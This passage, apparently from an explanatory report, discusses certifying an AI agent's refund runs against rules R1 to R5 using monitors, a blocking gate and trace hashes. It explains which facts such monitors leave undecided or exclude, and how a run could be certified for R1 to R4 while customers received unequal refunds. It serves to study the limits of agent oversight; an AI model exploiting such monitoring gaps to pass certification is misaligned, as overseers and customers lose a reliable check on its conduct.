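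No money moved for refund C, but without its entry, a reader who found the request in the log couldn't tell whether the shop had paid it and left the amount out of the total. Wang's system also produces a record for actions that a gate blocked or an agent abandoned.

An undecided fact belongs in its own field only if it can't change a verdict. If the mail server's log were missing for the minute when notice B went out, the entry for R4 would have to read "undecided" instead of "satisfied". The excluded items differ from undecided facts because the monitors never checked them. For example, judging whether a notice explains a refund depends on the meaning of its text, which Kekatos and colleagues place outside what such monitors can decide.

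R5 has to be among the exclusions because checking it requires comparing customers. If the agent had sent all three notices in the second customer's run, the shop could truthfully certify that run too for R1 to R4, even though the two customers got different refunds for the same complaint.

The gate caused a second breach of R5. It blocked refund C to keep the first customer's total within R3, so that customer received nothing for the third complaint, while the second customer received 170 euros for the same complaint.

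A certificate for R5 would have to cover a stated set of runs, such as every refund run in October. It would need the hash of each trace, evidence that no run is missing, and the shop's definition of like circumstances. A comparable customer in November could still receive a different amount, so the certificate would hold only for October.
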